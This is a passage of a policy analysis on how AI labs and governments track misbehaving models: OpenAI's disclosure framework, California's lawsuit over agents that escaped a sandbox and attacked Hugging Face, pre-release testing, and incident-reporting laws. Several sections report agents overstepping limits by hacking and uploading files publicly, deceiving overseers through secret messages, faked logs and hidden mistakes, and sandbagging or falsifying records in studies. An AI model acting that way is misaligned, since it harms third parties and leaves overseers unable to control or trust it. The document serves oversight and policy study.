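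The record is also skewed towards incidents that someone happened to find. Hugging Face could detect an intrusion and was willing to publish it, but a small business with a forgotten server might never notice one. OpenAI has the most entries in the table, but it also published the most about its own failures, and journalists and researchers have examined it most closely since July. The table is therefore poor evidence of which company tests most safely.

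### OpenAI's framework for disclosing incidents

Companies have some practice in reporting security breaches, but the wiki episode exposed a gap in reporting strange behaviour that breaks no obvious rule. The EU code of practice that OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. As The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* observed, a wiki full of agents' messages doesn't fit cleanly into either category.

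OpenAI responded on September 16 with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose such cases. The framework is voluntary and defines misalignment broadly, as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints.

Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes the procedure. Any employee can flag a possible incident. The safety and alignment teams then work out what happened, what they still don't know, whether it affected anyone outside the company, and whether to publish. They put each case on one of three tracks:

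- If a case needs little further investigation, OpenAI aims to publish it within six business days.
- If it needs a minor technical review, the target is 12 business days.
- Complex cases go on a "slow track", which has no fixed timetable. They may call for notice to third parties or a broader safety review.

The framework is an improvement for small oddities. Six business days is quick compared with the cases above, and OpenAI has promised to err towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain", as Reuters reported. But the incidents that would matter most to a regulator are the most likely to end up on the slow track. An attack like the one on Hugging Face involves an outside victim and takes weeks to reconstruct, so the framework would probably set no deadline for publishing an account of it.

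The company's own senior safety and alignment leaders also judge whether a flagged case needs investigation, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. The framework mainly covers telling the public about incidents. When OpenAI published it, a proposed mechanism for reporting them to the US government was still in the works. The technical report of August 26 has a similar gap. It promises clearer rules on who can pause a test or notify affected parties, but doesn't mention regulators among its examples.

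OpenAI released six reports along with the framework. In the earliest case, from October 2025, a model could not find the public data it was supposed to cite, so it uploaded a file to a temporary hosting service and tried to cite that instead. In April 2026, a group of agents that was supposed to work only with local files had trouble sharing them, so one agent put the files on the public internet and sent the others a link. Other models hid mistakes from users. In another case, an unreleased model in training passed on the message "You do not answer to corporations or governments," along with instructions to ignore OpenAI and hide cheating.

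These cases are useful to researchers, but OpenAI warned that they were not a full account of the misalignment it knew about, did not cover the full range of severity, and could not show how often such behaviour occurs. Two months later, California gave a much larger number in a lawsuit.

### The states' first response

Before the technical report came out, the Iowa Attorney General's Office and its counterparts in 14 other states told Altman in a letter dated August 3 that OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. They listed 11 categories of records for OpenAI to preserve, including everything on earlier intrusions and on employees' concerns about testing safeguards. They demanded that the company protect whistleblowers and asked it to stop all tests that prompt models to pursue advanced exploitation until it showed it could run them in a controlled way.

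The letter could not halt a test by itself, and it shows how little the states knew. The attorneys general wrote that their account was "based on public reporting", and they cited news stories and the two companies' own posts. Nearly two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, they were asking the company to keep the records that would show what had happened.

Alabama opened an investigation on August 21 and subpoenaed OpenAI for documents to find out whether the company had violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. Florida sought a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without third-party oversight, among other requirements, according to Tom's Hardware (*California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*).

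California Attorney General Rob Bonta, who had not signed the August letter, opened his own investigation. At the end of September he issued a subpoena covering the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information, and that it had strengthened its safeguards and notified affected organisations.

### California's lawsuit

Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16 in San Francisco Superior Court. He accuses the company of misleading the public about how safely it develops and tests its models, and of testing dangerous ones without adequate safeguards or oversight. No court has ruled on these allegations.

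According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reported that this was more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found.

Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are cases OpenAI itself reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. Some may be as minor as an agent uploading a file it shouldn't have. Without a list of the incidents and a definition of "lost control", an outsider can't tell how many reached another organisation's systems.

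California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about "the full universe of incidents known to the company". According to the complaint, as quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), OpenAI responded to subpoenas with some material that was already public, "self-serving blog posts", and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders, which described selected incidents only in general terms. The state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

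OpenAI disputes this. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had not stonewalled it (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). He said the suit seemed to "single out OpenAI" for a problem all the major AI labs had found. He also pointed to the technical report, the independent investigation OpenAI had commissioned, and the disclosure framework.

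OpenAI also says it has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. In response, California cites the Australian case, in which it says agents reached non-public data on government websites. This is consistent with the Australian government's statement about personal information, since data can be non-public without being personal. Based on the published facts, though, the Australian intrusion was much less serious than the Hugging Face attack.

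The public record supports some of the allegations better than others. California says that OpenAI ignored obvious signs of escape in the weeks before the attack. OpenAI's report documents several such signs, although "ignored" is unfair to the staff who rebuilt the software store in July. It is much harder to judge whether OpenAI withheld information, because that depends on the subpoenas and the company's replies. Both sides could be partly right. OpenAI evidently gave the state the total, but it could have held several briefings without handing over the details of each incident.

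The suit doesn't appear to rest on SB 53, California's frontier AI law. News accounts of the complaint don't mention that law and describe two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. The complaint may still cite SB 53 in support, because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" business practices and a breach of another statute can count as one. But a claim that OpenAI failed to report the Hugging Face attack under SB 53 would be awkward for the state, since its own emergency services official said the attack fell below the threshold.

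California is asking the court to order safer testing, make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. The penalties would be trivial for a company of OpenAI's size unless the court counted very many violations, so the order on testing matters more.

Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could require better monitoring of agents. He also thought that discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, could produce "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened". Myrow, who covers such cases, agreed that they can reveal internal records unless the parties settle before trial.

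## Government testing of models before release

While the state attorneys general were relying on news reports, the US government already had agreements with several developers to test their models before release. CAISI, now CAISSI, runs these tests. Britain has a similar arrangement through UK AISI. In both countries, testers see only what developers agree to give them.

### CAISI's agreements with developers

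Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first testing agreements in August 2024. CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Meta was not among the five companies with agreements. It later disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company during a test.

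The main public description of the agreements' terms is *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a press release from CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI can evaluate models before and after release and do other research with the developers. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part in the tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also support testing in classified environments.

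By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on leading models that were still unreleased. NIST didn't name those models or say at what stage CAISI saw them. The total may also include tests of models already on the market.

The press release mentions no minimum testing period, no power to delay a launch, and no duty to tell CAISI when one of the developer's own tests goes wrong. If CAISI finds a problem, the agreements support what NIST calls "voluntary product improvements". In practice, CAISI can warn the developer and other federal officials about a model, but the developer decides how to respond.

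### Who sees the results

CAISI used to publish some of its assessments. In June 2026, administration officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told it to stop while agencies carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. White House officials also told it to take down the May announcement. Rozen, Acharya and Shakil noted in *Trump adm to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* that the details had disappeared from the department's website.

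CAISI kept testing models internally and working with other agencies, so federal officials could still learn what it found. The public no longer could, and presumably neither could state regulators unless someone briefed them privately. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could help attackers, but the halt covered model assessments in general. Some officials saw it as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more control over testing. Others complained that the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

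### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on June 2, 2026. Most of it concerns protecting government and private computer systems from AI-enabled attacks. Section 3, on testing new models, gave agencies 60 days to set up the process.

The departments of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security must build a classified benchmark that measures how well a model can carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber work. They must also set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser.

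Developers can then join a voluntary framework and ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government jointly select these organisations, which get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* reports that the window for government access is at most 30 days, and that an unsigned draft had allowed 90. But the window comes before the release to partners, which may come well before the public launch, so the government could see a model with a staged release months before the public does.

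The order also states that nothing in Section 3 authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. A developer can decline to take part, and there is no penalty in the order for declining. The order gives the government no power to stop a release if the tests go badly.

The process provides early warning of only a narrow range of risks. The benchmark covers cyber capability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify on that ground. The order also does not cover incidents during a developer's own tests. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that carried out most of the Hugging Face breakout, so the 30-day window would not have applied to it.

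The provision on models under development is probably the most useful for this purpose, because a developer could use it long before release. For example, OpenAI could have asked for a determination as soon as its staff concluded on August 7 that Astra might have reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity, though asking would have been voluntary.

The agencies finished the framework around the August 1 deadline, and the White House arranged a meeting with companies to discuss it. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that an official confirmed this but gave no details of the framework's contents. The White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). By September 9, prominent organisations on the left and right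 had asked for its release, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The White House still hadn't published it on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The framework may contain stronger terms than the order. For example, it could include a request that developers report a sandbox escape during the 30 days. Nobody outside the process can check, so it is hard to conclude that the framework goes beyond what the order describes.

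### Who checks the NSA's judgement

In October, Mingyan Liu criticised the order in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Her main objection is that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. She calls this a "concentration of authority with no outside validation" and argues that it leaves nobody with the relevant expertise in a position to catch errors. She also objects that the order sets no public criteria for trusted partners, so nobody can properly assess whether an organisation qualifies.

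The first objection is mostly right. The NSA director makes the determination, and the officials the director must consult all work for the same administration. But the director doesn't write the test alone, because three departments share the job of building the benchmark.

Liu proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as third-party assessors. These centres have secure facilities and experience in AI and cybersecurity, and they don't depend on developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. She also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on the functions they perform.

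This would probably make the designations more accurate. The centres would be more independent of the developers than of the government, though, because they already work under contract to the Pentagon, which includes the NSA. Liu accepts that another assessor would take time and resources but considers this manageable. The time could matter more than she suggests if the assessor's work had to fit within the 30 days. Her proposal also leaves the order's scope unchanged, so it would not help officials learn about a failed test.

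### CAISSI moves closer to the White House

In October, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which summarised the report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to co-manage the centre. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

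On November 8, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. AP's sources were two former government officials who spoke anonymously. The White House didn't answer AP's specific questions about the centre, so the details of the arrangement remain unclear.

The centre was already weak. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Its director lost the job within days of starting in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its safety reports.

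Critics told AP that closer White House control could politicise the centre's work and that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, argued that treating model safety as a national security matter encourages secrecy and overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Others thought closer ties to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

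If CAISSI's staff found something alarming, a direct line to the White House could let them warn powerful officials faster than going through the Commerce Department. But the same officials want American companies to release models quickly, and the centre no longer publishes findings that would let anyone see whether they had ignored a warning. AP had no evidence that anyone had changed a result.

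### Britain's access

The British government set up UK AISI in 2023, and the institute has since built a strong reputation for testing. It has agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to test models before deployment, according to CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards*. These agreements are voluntary. Britain has no major frontier developer of its own, so the institute depends on foreign companies and, increasingly, on the US government.

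In September, Anthropic excluded the institute from one of its models, Mythos 5.1, for the first time, as ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* noted. Anthropic had made the model available only to a set of US organisations and said it was working with the US government to expand access.

A partial explanation came on September 24, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior US official told Politico that the administration wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners. The official's reason was "Because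 they're American companies," and the official said the policy applied to every new frontier model.

Britain kept some access despite the request. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release in early September. In a letter to a parliamentary committee that month, the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, cited that test as evidence of continuing access, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. In October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he didn't list the others. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* also quoted him as saying that anyone who relies on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

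If the US government uses its full 30 days and the developer then wants to launch, going second may still leave UK AISI with only a few days, or force it to wait until after release. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18 by the parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI safety. One is the legal weakness behind this problem, the lack of statutory powers for access to models. Another concerns controls on training, internal deployment and containment.

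### What government testers add

Government testers can have access to intelligence on foreign weapons programmes and on how other states attack networks. A company can hire excellent biologists and hackers, but it can't normally give them this intelligence. This matters for judgements like the one that helped keep Mythos 5.1 in Anthropic's lower cyber risk tier, because the NSA is probably better placed than Anthropic to tell whether an offensive technique is novel.

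The testers are also good at finding problems that companies miss, such as the universal jailbreaks that UK AISI found for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.3-Codex. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes October 2025 reports from Anthropic and OpenAI that they were working with the British and American centres to evaluate and strengthen their safeguards. Because these testers work with several developers, they can compare models that no single company could examine side by side before release.

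Early access also gives a government time to protect itself. If a new model can find flaws in the software that runs hospitals or power stations, officials can start fixing them before attackers get the model. This seems to be the main purpose of the 30-day window, and it can work even if the government has no power over the release. It is a good reason to have the window, but it is different from supervising how a company runs its tests.

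Some developers want the government to keep testing models before release. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, and companies told officials in June that they valued its role. David Sacks, then a White House AI adviser, warned that an overzealous process could slow deployment no matter who ran it. A short, well-staffed test would partly address that concern, but CAISI may struggle to offer one for every major model on its current budget.

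### What a test near the end can miss

Testing a model late in development works fairly well for measuring what it can do, such as whether it can exploit a browser, because the nearly finished version is usually the most capable. Even then, the model might hide its ability. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that Astra, when prompted to do so, could deliberately underperform on tests in ways that evaded monitors built to catch this. The finding doesn't show that Astra does this unprompted.

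A late test is less reliable for judging how a model will behave, because the model may recognise that it is being tested. The best-known evidence comes from *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, which Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI published in March 2026. They studied checkpoints of o3, a model OpenAI released in 2025, from a stage of training that came before any safety training. This stage used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, to improve o3's capabilities.

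The researchers tested the checkpoints for alignment and read the reasoning the model wrote before acting. At the start of training, the model wrote that it was in an alignment test in 2% of cases. By the end, it did so in 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests. The model never wrote this during capability tests. But in both kinds of test, it increasingly reasoned about how someone might grade or monitor its work, a broader habit the researchers call metagaming. In at least one test, metagaming increased while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase there.

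They then compared a late checkpoint from this stage with the version that OpenAI released, which had also been through safety training:

| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released model | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint | Misaligned actions, released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs to avoid a penalty | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Underperforming on questions to avoid a bad consequence | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
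| Claiming to have finished an impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | Not given | Not given |

In the log test, the late checkpoint misbehaved nearly every time, while the released model showed almost no misbehavior. The safety training may have worked, or the model may have learned to stop writing down its reasoning about the test while still being guided by it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not tell which, and a government tester with access only to the final version would not know that there was a change to explain.

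In the test of underperformance, however, the released model misbehaved more often than the checkpoint, so an outsider who tested only the checkpoint would have underestimated the problem. These results support testing at several points, including a late one.

The study's log test strongly pushed the model towards a goal, so the 95.2% is not an estimate of how often it would falsify records in ordinary use. o3 is now an old model, which limits the study as evidence about today's models, though the researchers found that metagaming also increased during more recent training runs.

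A tester who receives a single checkpoint of a model could get a very different impression depending on when in training the checkpoint was saved. Bharadwaj and Kirk, in *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3*, measured how often the open model OLMo 3 wrote that it was in a test. The rate was about 1% in the first stage of training. It rose substantially when the model learned from example answers, fell sharply when it learned from comparisons between better and worse answers, and rose again during reinforcement learning. About three more weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled the rate.

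Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a review of this research, describes the evidence as mixed. It cites one study in which awareness made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests on a safety benchmark, and another in which reasoning about being in a test made models less likely to take covert actions. In a further experiment, models trained on documents about how evaluations are designed scored as safer without ever writing that they were in a test. If that happens in practice, testers won't be able to judge whether to trust a score from the model's reasoning alone.

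Standard tests can also miss bad behaviour for more ordinary reasons. Charnock and colleagues describe Hacker-Opus, a reward-seeking Anthropic model. Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment in it, yet it was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate agents, told AP that older methods check only the result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight. A tester who doesn't check every step could miss a serious mistake.

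Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues for assessing models during training. Its concern is scheming, in which a model pursues its own goals and hides this from its developer. Apollo argues that a scheming model could pass a final test if it was good at choosing when to misbehave and its developers could not follow its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do in other situations. Signs of scheming might be visible partway through training and then disappear. Outside assessors could look for them by testing intermediate checkpoints, inspecting training data, and reviewing how the developer responded to warning signs.

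Apollo is "very uncertain" whether scheming is easier to detect during training, and it acknowledges that nobody has yet seen a scheming model emerge outside experiments. It also has an interest in assessments during training, because it intends to carry them out itself. But its practical argument is good. Testing the final model can delay the launch, which puts pressure on everyone to finish quickly, while tests of checkpoints can run alongside training.

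Governments could try this without a new law. CAISI has already tested unreleased models, and a developer could give it a series of checkpoints as easily as one. Developers would worry about leaks, and CAISI would need more staff. In the version of Apollo's proposal that needs the fewest resources, the government would send a fixed set of tests for the developer to run on its own checkpoints. This would expose little sensitive information and could start soon.

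Even very good model tests would not cover the company's own systems. The first signs of trouble at OpenAI were in its internal software store and in alerts to staff, and a government tester querying a copy of the model on a separate network would have seen neither. CAISI could have learned about the agents' message board in May if OpenAI had told it, but their agreement, as publicly described, doesn't require OpenAI to do so.

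## Reports that the law requires from developers

Developers also have some reporting duties even without an agreement with CAISI. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The EU's AI Act has applied to the most powerful general-purpose models since August 2025. All three require developers to publish or file documents about their models and to report some incidents after they happen, but none requires them to share test results as they come in.

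### California's SB 53

A California State Assembly committee analysis described SB 53 as a very light-touch bill that relies on transparency. The bill covers frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, meaning those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws.

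A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. Among other things, the framework must describe how the developer sets its risk thresholds, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased models from theft, responds to critical safety incidents, and manages the risks of using its models internally. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.

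A large developer must also publish a report by the time it deploys a new frontier model. The report, which can be a system card, must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far third-party evaluators took part. The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, except when the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A developer can therefore run all of its late-stage tests, including those by outside contractors, before the report is due.

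Under a separate rule for internal use, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from that use. Summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies in writing. The word "any" makes the rule weak, because the statute doesn't set a minimum number of assessments or a standard for them. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) warns that rules of this kind can give a company a reason to skip assessments or do them less rigorously. The duty to follow a published framework reduces this incentive somewhat, but the company writes the framework.

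Any frontier developer, large or small, must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. An ordinary report covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use was involved. The developer may send an amended report if it learns more, but doesn't have to.

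A large developer that fails to report, misleads the public about its compliance or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty clause doesn't mention smaller frontier developers, although they have to report incidents too.

Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, Cal OES must publish an anonymised, aggregated account each year of the incidents it has reviewed. Until then, outsiders have very little information. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the hearing on August 10 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local.

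### New York's RAISE Act

New York passed its own law in 2025, then amended it to follow California's closely. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's law, requires the same framework and release report, and defines a critical safety incident the same way. The law firm Wiley treated the amendments as final in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

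The incident deadline is much shorter, at 72 hours. The clock starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. This makes it harder for a company to delay the deadline by prolonging its investigation. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, but SB 53 doesn't define "discovering".

Developers send their reports to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and fees on developers fund the office. Large developers must register with the office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and renew the registration every two years. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

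The two laws also differ in who may see developers' reports, which could matter more in the long run than their more conspicuous differences. New York's office may share both incident reports and internal-use summaries with other government bodies. SB 53 expressly permits Cal OES to share incident reports and employees' disclosures, but it doesn't list internal-use summaries, and it limits access to those summaries to staff with a specific need to know. A summary that mentioned something like the message board that OpenAI's agents built might never leave a small group at Cal OES.

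New York's office can also make rules, and may consider additional reporting requirements where these would help safety and transparency. Cal OES has no comparable general power under SB 53. Its power to make rules about incident reports lets it accept equivalent federal reporting, but only the legislature can change the definition of an incident.

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union requires earlier notice. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model reaches 10²⁵ training operations or the developer learns that it will. That threshold is a tenth of the American one, and companies usually plan their computing budgets well ahead, so the notice can arrive before training ends. It doesn't have to include results from late-stage tests, which may not have started.

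Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but developers that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories send their safety framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. By the time they put a model on the European market, they must also give the AI Office a Model Report with evaluation results and their reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. Developers that file an interim report may get a short extension. The code also requires independent external evaluators in some circumstances.

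The Act requires developers of these models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code turns this into deadlines for an initial report, which depend on the harm:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure,
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes cyberattacks and a model copying out its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model),
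- ten days for a death,
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

The deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. If the incident continues, the company must send an update at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must also cover much more than California's, including the chain of events, the victims, the company's response and, eventually, the root cause.

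The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It gained the power to enforce these duties only on August 2, 2026, three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Developers of models already on the market by August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly concerned other parts of the Act, such as when the rules for high-risk AI systems take effect.

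| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025, with fines from August 2, 2026 |
| Training compute | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁵ operations |
| Before release | Published framework | Published framework and registration | Notice within two weeks, and framework to the AI Office |
| At release | Public report summarising risk assessments | Public report summarising risk assessments | Confidential Model Report |
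| Internal use | Summary of any risk assessment every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer specifies | The same, but the office must agree to a different schedule | Mainly the framework, if the model is never marketed |
| Incident trigger | Discovering the incident | Determining or reasonably believing that it occurred | Becoming aware of the model's involvement |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
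| Recipient | Cal OES, or another authority for imminent danger | Office in the Department of Financial Services, or another authority for imminent danger | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Incident report | Date, grounds, short statement, whether internal use was involved | The same | Harm, victims, chain of events, response, later the root cause |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |

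### Applying California's definition to an escape

The deadlines apply only if the event counts as a critical safety incident. Suppose a model escapes from a test and breaks into another company's systems, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, but nobody is physically hurt. That event would count if it met any one of the four parts of SB 53's definition.

The agents' attack does not count as *unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or stealing them, resulting in death or bodily injury*, because they attacked a company's servers rather than a frontier model. Even if they had stolen a rival's most valuable model, the theft would not count unless someone was killed or injured.

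The category *harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised* does not apply either, although the conduct closely matches two of the three kinds of behaviour in the law's definition of catastrophic risk: a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. The definition also requires a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Someone could argue that such a risk "materialises" once the behaviour occurs, even if the damage is small. Arnold and Llerena read the category as requiring the large-scale harm itself, which is the more natural reading. A fall in the victim's share price would not count towards the $1 billion, because the law excludes lost equity value.

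The category *loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury* is ruled out only by its injury condition. SB 53 doesn't define loss of control, but agents that break out of a sandbox and attack a third party would probably qualify as one.

The only reportable incident that doesn't require actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Whether a case qualifies is arguable, because the deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

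When Arnold and Llerena reviewed these conditions in July, public reporting did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Arnold and Llerena thought the models might simply have used every available means to solve the task. The evidence of deception is much stronger now. According to Mission Local, METR's August report described agents that left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log is about as clear an example of deceiving a developer's monitors as one could expect, though someone would still have to establish that the agents did it for that purpose.

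The condition about evaluations is probably satisfied too. The exclusion applies only to tests designed to elicit the deception in question, so an incident can be reportable even if it begins in a safety test. OpenAI was testing whether the agents could exploit software, and Arnold and Llerena note that, to their knowledge, it did not design the test to elicit an attack on a real company. But if a developer deliberately encouraged a model to deceive its way out of a sandbox during a test, it could argue that a real escape was part of what the test was designed to elicit.

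The remaining condition is an increase in catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest to meet. The attack caused limited financial harm and no injuries, so it was far less severe than the disasters in the statute. But OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed", as quoted in Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). It would be awkward for the company to call the attack a warning and also deny that it demonstrated a material increase in risk. Still, SB 53 gives no baseline for measuring an increase, and a developer could say that the attack only confirmed what its capability tests had already found.

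So the incident doesn't meet three of the limbs, and it is unclear whether it meets the fourth, on deception. The Cal OES official told legislators on August 10 that the attack fell below the threshold, more than two weeks before METR and OpenAI published their detailed findings. His statement doesn't settle how the deception limb applies to the faked logs. A spokesperson for the agency later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", which is true but doesn't settle that question either.

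The deception limb oddly leaves out a model that gets into a company's systems through an unsecured entry point and hides nothing. Such an incident is outside the definition unless somebody is hurt or the damage is enormous. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four incidents, and if that finding is right, the deception limb doesn't cover them. Arnold and Llerena also object that a developer may have to investigate for weeks to learn whether its model was deceptive, when a report is supposed to start that kind of investigation.

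A model could also fall below the compute threshold, in which case SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents but doesn't require it. Whether an early checkpoint counts as a frontier model is less clear, since the law defines one as a model that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the checkpoint's training may not have used that many yet.

### The same escape in New York and Europe

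New York's definition has the same four parts, so the result is also the same. Three parts are not met, and the deception part is arguable. The "reasonable belief" trigger would not change this, because it helps when a company is unsure of the facts, not when known facts fall outside the definition. It would help, for instance, if staff suspected that agents had faked a log but hadn't proved it. Illinois's SB 315, which requires annual audits, also has the same four parts.

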